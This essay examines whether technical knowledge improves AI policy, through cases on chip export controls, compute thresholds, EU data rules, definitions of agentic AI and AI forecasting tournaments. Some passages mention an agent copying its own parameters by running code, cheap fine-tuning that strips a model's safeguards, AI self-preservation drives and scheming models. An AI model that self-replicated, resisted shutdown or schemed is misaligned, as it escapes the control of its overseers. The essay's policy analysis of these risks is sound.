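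A lower tier covered weaker chips, whose sellers had to notify BIS before sending them to China. The table applies the main tests to five Nvidia chips. The scores are calculated from Nvidia's advertised speeds, and the H800's link speed comes from CSIS.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Restricted in 2022? | Restricted in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
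| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 300 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia made the H20 in response to the revised rule. The rule's lower tier started at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 scored 2,368 and had a density of about 2.9, so it fell outside that tier too.

RAND complained in February 2025 that the H20 was still a valuable chip because it has very fast memory. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to write each token. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can run a model with 70 gigabytes of parameters at no more than about 57 tokens a second for one user. The H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second, which limits it to about 48 tokens. The H20 can therefore be faster than the H100 at this task, even though its processing score is less than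 a sixth of the H100's.

This gap is harder to attribute to ignorance. Chip engineers knew in 2023 that memory speed limits how fast a model generates text, but models that reason at length before answering, and so generate far more tokens, only appeared in 2024. BIS had aimed its rule at training, and the main use it was trying to prevent changed within about a year.

The revision also contained errors that a chip engineer wouldn't necessarily have prevented, including one that was probably a proofreading failure. In reply to a comment, BIS said it was keeping the limit on link speed, although its new rule removed that limit, as the National Law Review confirms.

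Other comments did require technical knowledge. Several people told BIS that it had never properly defined an "operation". AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a total, which an engineer can count as one operation or two. If the multiplication and addition count as one, the A100 scores only 2,496 and doesn't need a licence. BIS agreed that the wording was ambiguous and worked out a clearer formula with its advisers. Anyone who had tried to calculate the score for a real chip would probably have noticed the problem.

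### Renting chips abroad

A company can use a chip without owning it. A Chinese developer can rent computers in Malaysia, send its data and instructions over the internet, and download the finished model. The chips never enter China, so rules about shipping them there don't apply.

This takes very little technical knowledge to understand, and the government understood it early. In October 2023, BIS wrote that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad that contained restricted chips, and asked cloud companies how it should respond. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close the gap, but the bill still needed Senate approval.

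BIS finally acted in November 2026, with a rule that took effect on the 19th. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to firms headquartered in China or with a parent company headquartered there. They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned customers.

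The gap stayed open for at least three years after officials described it in public. There were respectable reasons to hesitate. In the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim, who co-wrote RAND's commentary, points out that a cloud company can cut off a customer it is worried about at any time, whereas a government has little power over a chip that has already left the country. On that view, renting to Chinese companies is safer than selling to them. Renting also earns money for American companies and their partners. However officials weighed these motives, a better grasp of cloud computing would hardly have changed the balance.

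Heim describes a technical misunderstanding among policymakers he has talked to, who "just always love hardware" and assume that controls built into a chip will work. He tells them that computer security is generally terrible and that the iPhone took years of work to become as secure as it is. An official who didn't know this might rely on a chip to report its location or block forbidden work, then discover that someone with a laboratory and a few months could disable those controls.

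The new rule shows how little the public can usually learn about who supplied the technical knowledge. BIS (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, neither of which specialises in chips. They may have borrowed engineers from BIS or elsewhere. RAND had called BIS chronically short of money and staff and urged it to hire people who know chip hardware.

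### Thresholds for training compute

Limits on training compute raise a different difficulty, because their drafters mostly knew that they were using an imperfect measure. The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition that each parameter takes part in when the network runs forwards, and the other four belong to the backward pass.

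A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore needs

6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶ operations.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, uses the same figure, as did President Biden's 2023 order. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵, a tenth as high. If a company halved the training text for a model at the American threshold, training would take about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would exceed only the EU's threshold.

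The model's design matters as much as its size, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion for each token, training it on all 17 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the EU threshold. A legislator who hears only that a company has built a trillion-parameter model can't tell whether any of the laws cover it.

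The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning. California's law counts the computing power a developer uses for reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning, so its drafters had thought about the later stages of training. An official who checks a company's figure with the formula alone will get too low a number, and the error grows as companies do more reinforcement learning.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic disclosed that a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations fits current models badly. In the same article that criticised a limit on perplexity, he wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders' estimates of training compute had typically been too high.

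The effect in California is smaller than it sounds, because a company that has trained even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer and has some duties. But the law requires a published report when a company releases a new frontier model, so it doesn't require one for a Claude model below the threshold. A company could therefore release a model better than any of its rivals' without having to publish a report. Companies may publish one anyway, and the EU's lower threshold may cover some of the same models.

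Two trends can make a fixed compute threshold outdated. Heim says in his interview that the compute used for leading models had been doubling every six months. At that rate, a developer that used 2 × 10²⁵ operations for one model would pass 10²⁶ about 14 months later. According to RAND, better methods have also halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, what took 10²⁶ operations takes only 10²⁵ about 27 months later. The threshold can therefore end up covering too many ordinary models if the first trend dominates, or missing very capable ones if the second does.

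The drafters clearly expected their compute thresholds to need adjusting. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold and apply the stricter rules to individual models below it. California has its technology department recommend changes to the definitions every year. The drafters chose compute because a company can calculate it before training begins, whereas it can't test a model's abilities that early.

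The people who set the compute threshold couldn't have known how much compute companies would be using in 2026, but they could have estimated it better if companies had shared their figures. Anthropic knew its own figures while outsiders were overestimating them. Non-specialists can't get this kind of industry knowledge from a course, and independent specialists can't get it either. A legislature can get it by requiring companies to report the compute they use for every major model, including those below the threshold. The people who revise the threshold could then use those reports.

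### Data "free of errors"

Article 10 of the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, set a requirement that looks like the result of plain ignorance. The data for training and testing high-risk systems had to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete".

No large dataset is free of errors. If a hospital has doctors label 100,000 scans and two doctors disagree about 3% of them, at least 3,000 labels are open to dispute, and some of those disputes may be impossible to settle. Developers sometimes add errors deliberately to protect people's privacy or make a system more robust. Anyone who has worked with a real dataset for a week would know that a company couldn't comply with a requirement for error-free data.

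The Commission's drafters probably also knew this. A recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the draft, called for data that were "sufficiently" relevant, representative and free of errors "in view of the intended purpose", but the article that would bind companies lacked that qualification. EU governments and the European Parliament softened the wording during negotiations, and the final act requires data that are free of errors "to the best extent possible".

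The original sentence never became binding, so it took up some of companies' and officials' time and worried them but did little other harm. People caught the mistake because the draft was published, as is ordinary practice, and they had three years to complain about it. BIS's limits on chips, by contrast, took effect two weeks after the bureau released them.

### Definitions of agentic AI

Drafters have more trouble describing systems that hardly existed when they began work. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven official and private descriptions of agentic AI with the technical documentation of six developers. They concluded that all eleven were technically inaccurate in some way and sorted the mistakes into four types:

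- treating a system as if it had a human mind;
- assuming that agentic AI must consist of several agents working together;
- treating autonomy as a matter of degree;
- describing an agent as learning continuously from experience.

Two of these criticisms are convincing. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in EU institutions, and a European Commission report both use "agentic AI" only for systems in which several agents work together. But a single model can do just as much damage if it runs in a loop and has permission to change a database. A company could avoid a law that used this definition by giving all the work to one agent.

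The criticism about learning is mostly right too. The government of New South Wales describes agents that adapt "continuously through learning", but in most products the model's parameters stay fixed after release. The software saves notes about earlier work and adds them to the text the model processes next time. If a regulator required a new safety certificate whenever a model "learned" something, companies might have to apply for one every day or never, depending on how a court interpreted the word. But Osmond and Jego go too far in saying that the system "has not changed at all". An agent that has saved a wrong instruction in its notes will behave differently afterwards, even with the same parameters, so a regulator may have good reason to test it again.

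Their other claims are more doubtful. They insist that language models don't reason because they only predict tokens. That describes how a model produces its output, but it doesn't settle whether the process amounts to reasoning, which is disputed in philosophy as much as in computing. Their certainty is odd when models are producing important new results in mathematics. They also write that a model generates the most probable next token, but the software usually draws one at random according to the probabilities, which makes some text watermarks possible.

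Osmond and Jego also criticise the G7 for warning about models that replicate themselves. They say a model can only write code, and that this code might copy files if somebody ran it in a badly protected environment. That is the situation that worries people, because an agent that can use a command line runs its own code and might be able to copy its parameters if it could reach the files containing them. Osmond and Jego argue that regulators should look at the whole system, including its tools and permissions, but here they look only at the model.

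The claim that autonomy comes in degrees is not obviously wrong. An agent may ask for approval before every action, only before payments, or never. Osmond and Jego's own definition refers to "minimal human intervention", which is also a matter of degree. It describes a system that perceives, plans and adapts, although they criticize other people for using words like these.

The survey attributes the mistakes to a lack of computer scientists and engineers at the drafting stage, but it cites no evidence about who drafted the eleven texts. One comes from NIST, a standards agency full of scientists and engineers, and another is a bank's press release. Only the AI Act is a binding law, and it doesn't use the term "agentic AI". Its broad phrase "varying levels of autonomy" was probably deliberate, since a narrow technical description from 2021 would have been out of date before the act passed.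 The survey finds no case in which a bad definition let a harmful system escape regulation or stopped a harmless one, so the harm so far is mainly a risk that somebody will copy these phrases into a law.

A definition can also be too broad on purpose. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. An article in Reason magazine argued in November that the bill would make today's AI illegal. A staffer could check that claim by trying to name a product on sale that has each trait, which takes some practical knowledge of current systems.

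Even if every trait fits some existing product, the sponsors may not have misunderstood the technology. Their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI, so they may be happy for it to affect current systems. Casar has since said his priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. He may have accepted the criticism, or may just think a narrower bill is more likely to pass.

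### The price of fine-tuning

The clearest example of a technical fact changing someone's mind is an anecdote from Daniel Eth, who encourages people with technical backgrounds to work on AI policy. He heard about an influential policymaker who had only recently learned that fine-tuning a model takes a small fraction of the compute needed to train it. After learning this, the policymaker apparently came to support restricting the release of some open-weight models.

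Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning all of its parameters on 10 million tokens, enough for many thousands of examples, takes 6 × 10¹⁸, or a millionth as much. A modern AI chip might perform 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations in an hour, and CSIS uses a price of $2 an hour for renting an H800. At that price, the original training would cost about $9 million and the fine-tuning less than $10.

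Somebody who assumes that removing a model's safeguards costs millions will think that only a large company or a government could do it. At $10, students could do it too, though they would still need suitable examples and some skill, neither of which is rare. The policymaker needed only conceptual knowledge to avoid this mistake, and could have got it from a few minutes' conversation.

The story is weak evidence, though. Eth doesn't name the policymaker or his own source, and he has an interest in showing that technical people are useful in government. The story also doesn't show that a vote or a rule changed as a result. Legislators who know that fine-tuning costs $10 would at least be arguing about the real situation, but they could still favor different policies. Another legislator might decide to protect open-weight models because a small hospital or a school could afford to adapt one.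 A third might conclude that restrictions are pointless once good models are already on the internet.

### Hindsight, haste and secrecy

Of these cases, only the 2022 chip rule combines a known gap in the drafters' knowledge with large, measurable harm, and officials knew about the gap for most of the time it was doing harm. The cases are a poor sample for judging how much harm ignorance does, because people notice a technical mistake when it leads to an embarrassing failure. They overlook a rule that was, say, 20% less effective than it could have been, or a good bill that a staffer never drafted because she didn't know it was possible. Nobody collects the technical rules that non-specialists got right, either.

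A fairer test would select cases before anyone knew the results. Researchers could randomly sample technical provisions from newly introduced bills, 100 from offices with technical staff and 100 from offices without, and ask specialists to mark the ones that depend on a factual mistake. If, for example, they found 15 mistaken provisions in the first group and 20 in the second, technical staff would seem to prevent about a quarter of the mistakes. Even this might be an overestimate, since an office that hires engineers may also be more careful in other ways. Asking each office how long it had to write the provision and which companies it had met would help separate mistakes caused by ignorance from those caused by haste or lobbying.

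For now, the most useful comparison may be between the chip rule and the EU's demand for perfect data. Both began with a mistake that outsiders could spot. The EU published its draft years before the law took effect, which gave outsiders time to get the mistake corrected before it did any harm. BIS couldn't easily publish a draft that early. It argued in 2023 that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment, and RAND describes a similar case in 2024. News of a plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, came out that July, the restriction followed in December, and China probably stockpiled the memory in between.

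A government that has to keep a rule secret until shortly before it takes effect can't rely on the public to find mistakes, and it can't safely show the draft to the companies it will restrict. It needs staff who know the industry well enough to ask how Nvidia could modify a finished chip.

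## Whether technical knowledge improves forecasts about AI

The officials who wrote the 2022 chip rule also misjudged how quickly Nvidia would get round it. They expected it to take years, and it took about a month. Someone who knew how companies finish their chips would have predicted better, but that forecast concerned only one company's next move. Strategists also need broader forecasts, such as when AI will be able to do most of a researcher's job or how fast AI companies will grow. It is less obvious that knowing machine learning helps with those.

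*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI experts, questioned whether its own respondents could forecast AI progress well. A long study of political forecasting had found that experts did worse than crude extrapolation, and AI progress may be even harder to predict because it relies on scientific breakthroughs. But long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware has been quite regular, and experts who know the trends in AI might be able to use them to make better forecasts. Several groups have since collected forecasts about AI and checked them against what happened.

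### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a staffer gives a 70% chance that some model will solve at least half the problems in a benchmark by June. If one does, her score is

(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

If none does, it is 0.49. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

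Squaring the difference discourages exaggeration. If the staffer's 70% is right, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she claims to be certain, it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Scores depend on how hard the questions are, so it is fair to compare people's scores only if they answered the same questions.

In a report on an AI forecasting system, Stadie, Kang and colleagues (2025) give scores of about 0.111 for superforecasters and 0.145 for the public, where lower is better. Superforecasters are people who were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. A forecaster would get roughly the superforecasters' score by always giving 67% to what ends up happening, and roughly the public's score by always giving it 62%.

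### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022, allows a direct comparison of experts with superforecasters. According to Bridget Williams and the institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another.

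The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025. It reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change, or that the current trend would continue. Neither assumption requires expertise. The institute says this result was partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the assumption that the trend would continue.

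On AI, the experts did better. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

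If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both are much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more.

The experts' lead on the AI questions may reflect optimism about the technology they work on rather than technical knowledge. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60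 million. The four AI results also aren't independent tests, because they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models.

The tournament also gives strategists little help in choosing whose long-range views to trust. People's accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the major risks to humanity by 2100.

### Steinhardt's contests

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts on four benchmarks through the platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. The best score on MATH, one of the four, was then about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt thought the second figure was remarkably bold, and wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%. In the summer of 2022, Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%.

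That year, Steinhardt had the impression that other experts had underestimated progress even more than the paid forecasters. He then published his own forecasts for June 2023 and reviewed them in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The best MATH score was 69.6%, close to the middle of his range, and the best MMLU score was also well within the range he gave for it. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did worst, mainly because they badly underestimated the MMLU score.

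He also looked at the 2022 tournament, although its questions were about 2024 and he had to use newer Metaculus forecasts in place of the real results. The AI experts again looked better than the superforecasters, who in the first round gave only a 5% chance that scores on MATH would pass 55%. The experts' advantage may have had little to do with understanding the technology, because Minerva came out close to the first-round deadline and they may just have heard about it in time.

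Machine-learning knowledge alone can't explain why experts did better in the second year, because the 2021 experts had it too. Steinhardt points out that the earlier opinions came from hallway conversations, while the later ones were written probabilities with a little money at stake. Experts who register a forecast may also be better forecasters than those who don't.

Technical knowledge did let Steinhardt check his reasoning. He had listed the improvements he expected to raise scores on MATH, such as bigger models and better ways of getting them to work step by step, and estimated how much each would add. Most of them happened, but he had forgotten that bigger models usually also train on more data, which he could correct the next time. Someone who had only extended a line on a graph would have had less to learn from.

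Industry knowledge can be more useful than either method. A commenter on Steinhardt's review had taken part in both Hypermind and the tournament, but skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result for months before the public did.

### A panel of 339 experts

The institute now runs a larger study, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025 and asks for new forecasts every month. At its launch that November it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

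The panel's four groups of experts, which include computer scientists and policy specialists, made similar forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the groups in pairs on each question about AI progress and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. This is some evidence that training in machine learning doesn't change people's forecasts much, but the policy group includes staff of RAND, Epoch AI and GovAI, who follow AI closely. A policy staffer who covers 40 topics might answer quite differently. Agreement between the groups also doesn't show that their forecasts are accurate.

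Forecasts differ more within the groups than between them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less. If it happens, a forecast of 81% scores 0.04 and one of 30% scores 0.49, where lower scores are better.

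Superforecasters gave much the same answers as experts on 69% of the questions about progress and expected less progress on 26%. The public expected less progress than experts on 71%. For example, the median expert thought self-driving cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030. The public said 12% and superforecasters said 8%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute corrected it after readers objected. The question had asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best description of events, so the 23% was a forecast of that share, not the probability of rapid progress. Catching the mistake required careful reading of the question but no knowledge of machine learning.

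### What changed in 2026

In April and May 2026, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 for a second time, on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's barely changed.

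Superforecasters are no longer always the more cautious group. The same survey asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't seem to have published overall accuracy scores for the panel yet, but two early results suggest that its members are still too cautious. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, and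 that earlier models had already solved three between them.

The other result concerns the length of software tasks that models can complete with 80% success. This was 1.5 hours when the April survey opened, and the three groups' median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

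### Benchmarks and revenue

People who follow AI closely can predict benchmark results a year ahead quite well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines forecasts from 421 people, 73% of whom reported some professional or academic experience in AI.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
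| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were furthest off in the last two rows, in opposite directions. Some people also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it for the benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. But even from the correct figure, the two- or threefold annual growth that many people assumed would have led to at most $19.2 billion.

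The median forecaster also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and similar weapons to "high", which OpenAI did. Strategists usually care more about revenue and weapons than about benchmarks, and knowing how models learn is little help in predicting how many companies will pay for one. Epoch AI doesn't report scores by AI experience, so its analysis can't show whether the 27% with none did worse, though anyone with the full data could probably check quickly.

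### Technical skill and safety concepts

Training in machine learning doesn't necessarily teach people the concepts that strategists use to think about risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate courses or work experience in machine learning. Of these, 63% had at most heard the name "instrumental convergence", which is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off. According to the paper's summary, only 21% had heard of the concept, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

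Some of this is unfamiliar vocabulary. In the same survey, 43% were equally unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", a textbook term for choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, a claim close to instrumental convergence that doesn't use the term.

People who knew the safety terms tended to worry more. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than people, thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But most links were weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion.

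Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to read it. The sample makes these explanations hard to separate, because only about a tenth of the people invited took part, and most of the safety researchers among them came from the fellowship where Field did the study.

In a small experiment within the survey, respondents each read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and then answered the questions about risk again. Their opinions barely changed. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested only five minutes of reading, which is a poor substitute for a course.

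These answers are also opinions, and nobody can yet score them for accuracy. For example, people disagree about whether training will produce scheming models, and there is no set date when the question will be settled. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

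### A trial that would help

These studies compare people who had already chosen their careers, and AI researchers differ from superforecasters and the public in many ways besides technical knowledge. None of the studies taught non-specialists machine learning and then scored their forecasts.

A trial could randomly divide 300 legislative staffers and think-tank researchers with no background in machine learning into three groups. The first would take a 25-hour course on machine learning, the second would spend the same time practising forecasting with feedback on their scores, and the third would receive no training until after the trial. Everyone would then answer the same 40 forecasting questions about the following year.

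If AI advances quickly and most of the questions are about whether a model will reach some benchmark score, a course that only made people more excited about AI would seem to improve their judgement. About half the questions should therefore be ones that enthusiasts tend to get wrong, such as how worried the public will be. The organisers should also score questions about benchmarks separately from those about revenue, laws and accidents, because the course might improve only the benchmark forecasts.

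If people's average Brier scores had a standard deviation of 0.04 (an invented figure), the trial would usually detect a difference of about 0.016 with 100 people in each group. That is roughly half the gap between superforecasters and the public in Stadie and colleagues' figures. A smaller benefit might not show up. It would also be wise to repeat the trial in another year, since one surprising model could determine many of the answers.

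### Forecasts from AI systems

A staffer who needs a forecast can now also get one from an AI system. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests such systems on a changing set of questions about the future. Its human scores come from forecasts that 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public made in 2024.

In February 2026, the expert panel's median dates for AI to overtake superforecasters ranged from 2028 to 2033, depending on the group, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were already statistically level with superforecasters by July. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that improving AI systems are being compared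 with a fixed human score. The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

People and AI systems competed in the same season of a more recent contest. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance. A team of all 274 systems did much worse, so it matters which system the staffer uses. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

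This makes it less important for non-specialists to be good forecasters, at least on questions with a clear answer and a date. But ForecastBench draws on economic data, armed conflicts and prediction markets, so the results don't show that AI systems are equally good at predicting developments in AI. Alexander also considers it an open question how well AI systems handle conditional forecasts, which policy people often need. For example, a legislator deciding whether to require licences for large training runs wants to know how likely a serious accident would be with and without the law. At most one of those forecasts can be checked, and the legislator still has to decide what counts as a serious accident before asking an AI system for either.

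## How a non-specialist can test a technical claim

A legislator who asks two advisers how likely a serious AI accident is may get very different answers. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how someone in that position can choose between the advisers. He calls such a person a novice, meaning that she has no opinions on the subject that she trusts and can't become an expert before she has to decide. He compares her to a juror who didn't see the crime but can find out which of two eyewitnesses was there and which has good eyesight.

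### Goldman's five sources of evidence

According to Goldman, a novice can look at:

- the arguments the two experts give;
- whether other experts agree with them;
- how other qualified people rate them, including through degrees and jobs;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

The experts' arguments are the hardest evidence for a novice to use. Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, which only people in the field can check, from exoteric ones, which anyone can. Whether a paper's method suits its question is esoteric, while its publication date is exoteric. Most steps in a technical argument are esoteric, so the novice usually can't judge the argument itself. She can still watch the debate, and if one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are an unreliable sign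 of expertise, because practised debaters give them too. An engineer who rarely speaks in public may do worse at a hearing than a lobbyist who has made the same points for years.

Credentials show that their holders satisfied the people who awarded them, but they are less useful in AI because the methods change quickly. Someone who finished a doctorate in 2018 did so before today's language models existed, and a job at a famous AI company may show skill at engineering rather than good judgement about risk. Reputation among colleagues is better evidence, but outsiders seldom hear about it unless they have interactional expertise, as Collins did among the physicists.

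An expert's interests are often the easiest thing to find out. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies paid for by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. When experts disagree about AI, both sides often have an interest. One expert may own shares in an AI company, while the other runs an institute whose donors worry about AI. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect, because the other experts a novice consults will have it too.

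Alvin Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust. A non-specialist can't yet judge a forecast of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check it. In the same way, anyone can now check who correctly predicted last year's benchmark scores. Track records help less with disputes that have no set date for an answer, such as the one about AI scheming.

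### When agreement adds evidence

It is tempting to side with whichever expert has more supporters. Goldman shows with some probability theory that extra supporters may add nothing.

Suppose the legislator thinks it equally likely that a safeguard works or doesn't. An expert tells her that it works. He would say so 80% of the time if it did and 20% of the time if it didn't, so his opinion multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and raises the probability to 80%. A second expert then agrees with him. Her opinion multiplies the odds by

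P(she agrees | he says it works, and it does) / P(she agrees | he says it works, and it doesn't)

If the second expert is equally reliable and has tested the safeguard separately, she is 4 times as likely to agree with the first expert when he is right as when he is wrong. Her agreement raises the odds that he is right to 16 to 1, or 94%. If she simply repeats whatever he says, she would agree either way, so the legislator should stay at 80%. Goldman points out that the second expert doesn't have to be a slavish follower for this to happen. Her agreement also adds nothing if she would agree 40% of the time whether he was right or wrong.

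An expert who reads a colleague's argument, looks hard for mistakes and ends up convinced adds some evidence that he is right, because her judgment is partly independent of his even though she started from his work. If she would agree 90% of the time when he is right and 60% of the time when he is wrong, her agreement is 1.5 times as likely when he is right. It would raise the probability that he is right from 80% to 86%.

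People who support a technical claim about AI are often less independent than they look. Ten researchers at one company may all be relying on the same internal test, and they share an employer who may not want them to disagree in public. Five news stories about a company's blog post are one source. Data can also be copied. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of some safety benchmarks, discarded one file of human judgements because it repeated another exactly, and counting both would have made two people seem to agree perfectly.

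A small group can deserve more trust than a large one. Goldman says he wouldn't expect a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes creationists depend more on the opinions of a few leaders.

Philosophers have since objected that these tests, though useful, take expertise to apply, so a novice can't use them well enough to decide which expert is right. For example, two teams may seem to have confirmed a result independently when both used the same dataset, and only someone who had read both papers closely would notice. A novice who thinks she can judge such things may be overstepping as badly as a physicist who gives medical advice.

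This is a strong objection to relying on Goldman's tests to choose between experts. It matters less when checking a particular claim, because non-specialists can often verify the facts that show what the claim means.

### Six questions

A non-specialist can put these questions to almost any claim about an AI system:

1. What exactly did they measure?
2. What did they compare it with?
3. Who chose the tasks?
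4. What did they leave out?
5. Who checked the result?
6. What would show that the claim is false?

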